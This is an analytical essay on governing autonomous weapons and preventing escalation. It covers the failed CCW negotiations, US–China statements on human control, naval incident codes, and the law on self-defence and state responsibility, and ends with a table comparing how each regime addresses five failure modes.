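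In November, the convention's review conference had to decide what to do with the report. Halfway through, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the conference works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the central sentence proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 a.m. both were gone.

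The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that states serious about one will have to pursue it elsewhere. A more hopeful reading is that the experts' list of measures remains a common reference, and that a navy can adopt a cap on engagements now without waiting for Russia.

The failure probably matters less for escalation than for the protection of civilians, because even the stronger drafts were mostly about conduct within a war. In the preamble to a 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly did refer to autonomous weapons "lowering the threshold for and escalation of conflicts", but the preamble sets out concerns and creates no duties.

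### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put this in their written accounts of the meeting, which makes it the clearest commitment between the two rivals. It is not a treaty, and neither side can inspect the other's software. It also leaves "control" undefined, so a president who spends five minutes choosing from options on a screen would presumably satisfy it. A government might argue that a president who authorised retaliation in advance had also made the decision.

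Presidents Trump and Xi discussed a wider range of uses in Shenzhen in November 2026, but less of what they discussed is in writing. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

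If Bessent's description is accurate, the understanding covers conventional weapons, where two automated fleets are much more likely to meet. But "involved" is vague enough to describe an officer who spends three minutes on each target, one who spends 36 seconds, or one who set the parameters last week, so China and the United States could both keep the promise and still deploy the underwater fleets.

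An arrangement for dealing with incidents may help more than another general principle. In September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents an American and a Chinese perspective on what the two countries could do about acceptable uses of AI in national security. Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident or how quickly the other must answer. Those details matter because India said nothing about its stray missile for two days, which would be far too long if the other side's defences responded in seconds.

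Older naval agreements offer a model. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their ships would not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other, and that their navies would meet regularly to discuss incidents. In 2014 China, the United States and other Pacific countries adopted a voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea, which advises captains not to point weapons or fire-control radars at other ships. Such codes let each side know in advance what the other will regard as threatening, which the designers of the two underwater fleets did not know. But these codes were written for captains, who can recognise a signal and allow for a clumsy one. A version for machines would have to specify how a vehicle responds when an unknown vessel jams its sonar, and both navies would have to program the same response.

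### May a leader delegate the decision to use force?

The UN Charter's rules on force bind the state and do not specify who in the government must decide to use force. So international law does not plainly ban delegating that decision to a general or a machine. Governments already delegate it to some extent. American commanders have standing authority to defend their units, and Eisenhower's instructions gave some generals advance authority to use nuclear weapons.

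National law may be stricter. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents claim authority to repel sudden attacks. A standing order that let an unmanned fleet strike another country's territory would stretch that claim, because the president would not have judged whether a sudden attack was under way.

The stronger legal objection is that a machine may be unable to apply the law. Self-defence requires an armed attack or, in the view of many states, an imminent one, and the response must be necessary and proportionate. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that a minor border clash may fall short of an armed attack, but the United States maintains that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. Two navies could each follow sound advice from their own lawyers and still program their vessels with different rules on whether a warning shot permits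 force in response.

The law's most useful rule against escalation may be that self-defence generally does not allow a victim to strike back as punishment once an attack is over. A government that loses a cutter to a malfunctioning vessel can demand an explanation and compensation, but it may use force only if it needs to stop a continuing attack. A person can apply that rule by waiting to see whether more shots come, but a system with orders to fire at the source of any attack would fire without waiting.

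### Who answers for a mistake?

Suppose the patrol vessel sinks a harmless ship because its software mistook the ship for an attacker. In Deeks's view, the state should not bear responsibility for an unlawful use of force if it acted in good faith and its mistake was objectively reasonable. A machine cannot act in good faith, so both conditions have to be judged by the conduct of the people who tested the vessel, wrote its rules and sent it to sea. The legal test therefore applies to the time when someone set the limits, rather than the time when the vessel fired.

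This standard suits the problem well because it gives governments a reason to do the testing that the claim depends on. A navy would have a poor defence if it had never tested its vehicles against other unmanned craft, particularly since Deeks thinks such a clash is now foreseeable. It would have a better one if it had tested thoroughly and then met something truly new.

The contrary view is that a state's responsibility does not depend on its intent. The general rules on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission drafted in 2001, require only that an act be attributable to the state and breach one of its obligations. Intent matters only if the obligation itself requires it. If the ban on force has no such requirement, a state owes reparation for the sunken ship however carefully it tested the vessel that sank it.

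The dispute therefore depends on how to read the ban itself, and the case law doesn't settle it. In 2003, the International Court of Justice considered whether Iran had attacked American shipping in the 1980s, and gave weight to whether a missile and a mine had been aimed at particular ships. But the court was considering whether the United States could claim self-defence, which is a slightly different question from whether Iran owed anything for the damage.

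Each answer has a drawback. Excusing reasonable mistakes might tempt a government to call every mistake reasonable, and the victims' government couldn't check the claim if the software was secret. Strict responsibility avoids that argument but gives the government more to lose by admitting what happened. The United States avoided this problem in the Vincennes case by agreeing in 1996 to pay the victims' families without accepting legal liability. Payment can calm a dispute, but that agreement took nearly eight years, and a crisis between two automated fleets would need a remedy within the hour.

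### Five failures

The table below assumes that everyone obeys the rule or adopts the proposal in full. "Prevented" means that the failure could no longer lead to an unwanted attack, and "reduced" means that it would be less likely or less damaging. No rule in the table restricts a weapon to actions that no other state would treat as an attack. Only that restriction would ensure, without relying on foresight, that acting within human-set parameters prevents escalation. The Pentagon's exemption for defensive systems comes closest, but it only lets those systems skip a review and does not require other weapons to be defensive.

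| | Directive 3000.09 | Senate draft (not law) | UN draft of 2025 and Red Cross proposals (not binding) | US–China statements and incident channel | Law on the use of force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False warning** | Reduced: realistic tests catch some sensor errors | Reduced: AI could not decide on a nuclear launch, but a president could still believe a false alarm | Reduced: limits on area and engagements shrink the damage | Reduced: a person decides on nuclear use | Reduced: a careless mistake carries legal costs |
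| **Interaction between two systems** | Reduced: tests include an adaptive enemy, but not its secret rules | Reduced: an operator can stop one side, given time and a working link | Reduced: a cap on engagements ends one side's part | Prevented for nuclear weapons, untouched for others | Reduced: each reply must be necessary and proportionate |
| **Too little time to review** | Untouched: no minimum time | Untouched: supervision is required, but not time | Reduced: people must be able to intervene in time | Untouched: a president may have only minutes | Untouched: no minimum time |
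| **Moving threshold** | Reduced: changed software needs new tests | Reduced: targeting records can reveal the change | Reduced: a system may not rewrite its own parameters, though people may | Untouched: no shared definition of an attack | Reduced: a forecast alone rarely justifies force |
| **Misreading by the adversary** | Untouched: covers only American systems and their operators | Untouched: records stay with the Pentagon | Untouched: no duty to tell a rival the limits | Reduced: a channel allows a quick explanation, if both sides use it | Untouched: each government first judges for itself |
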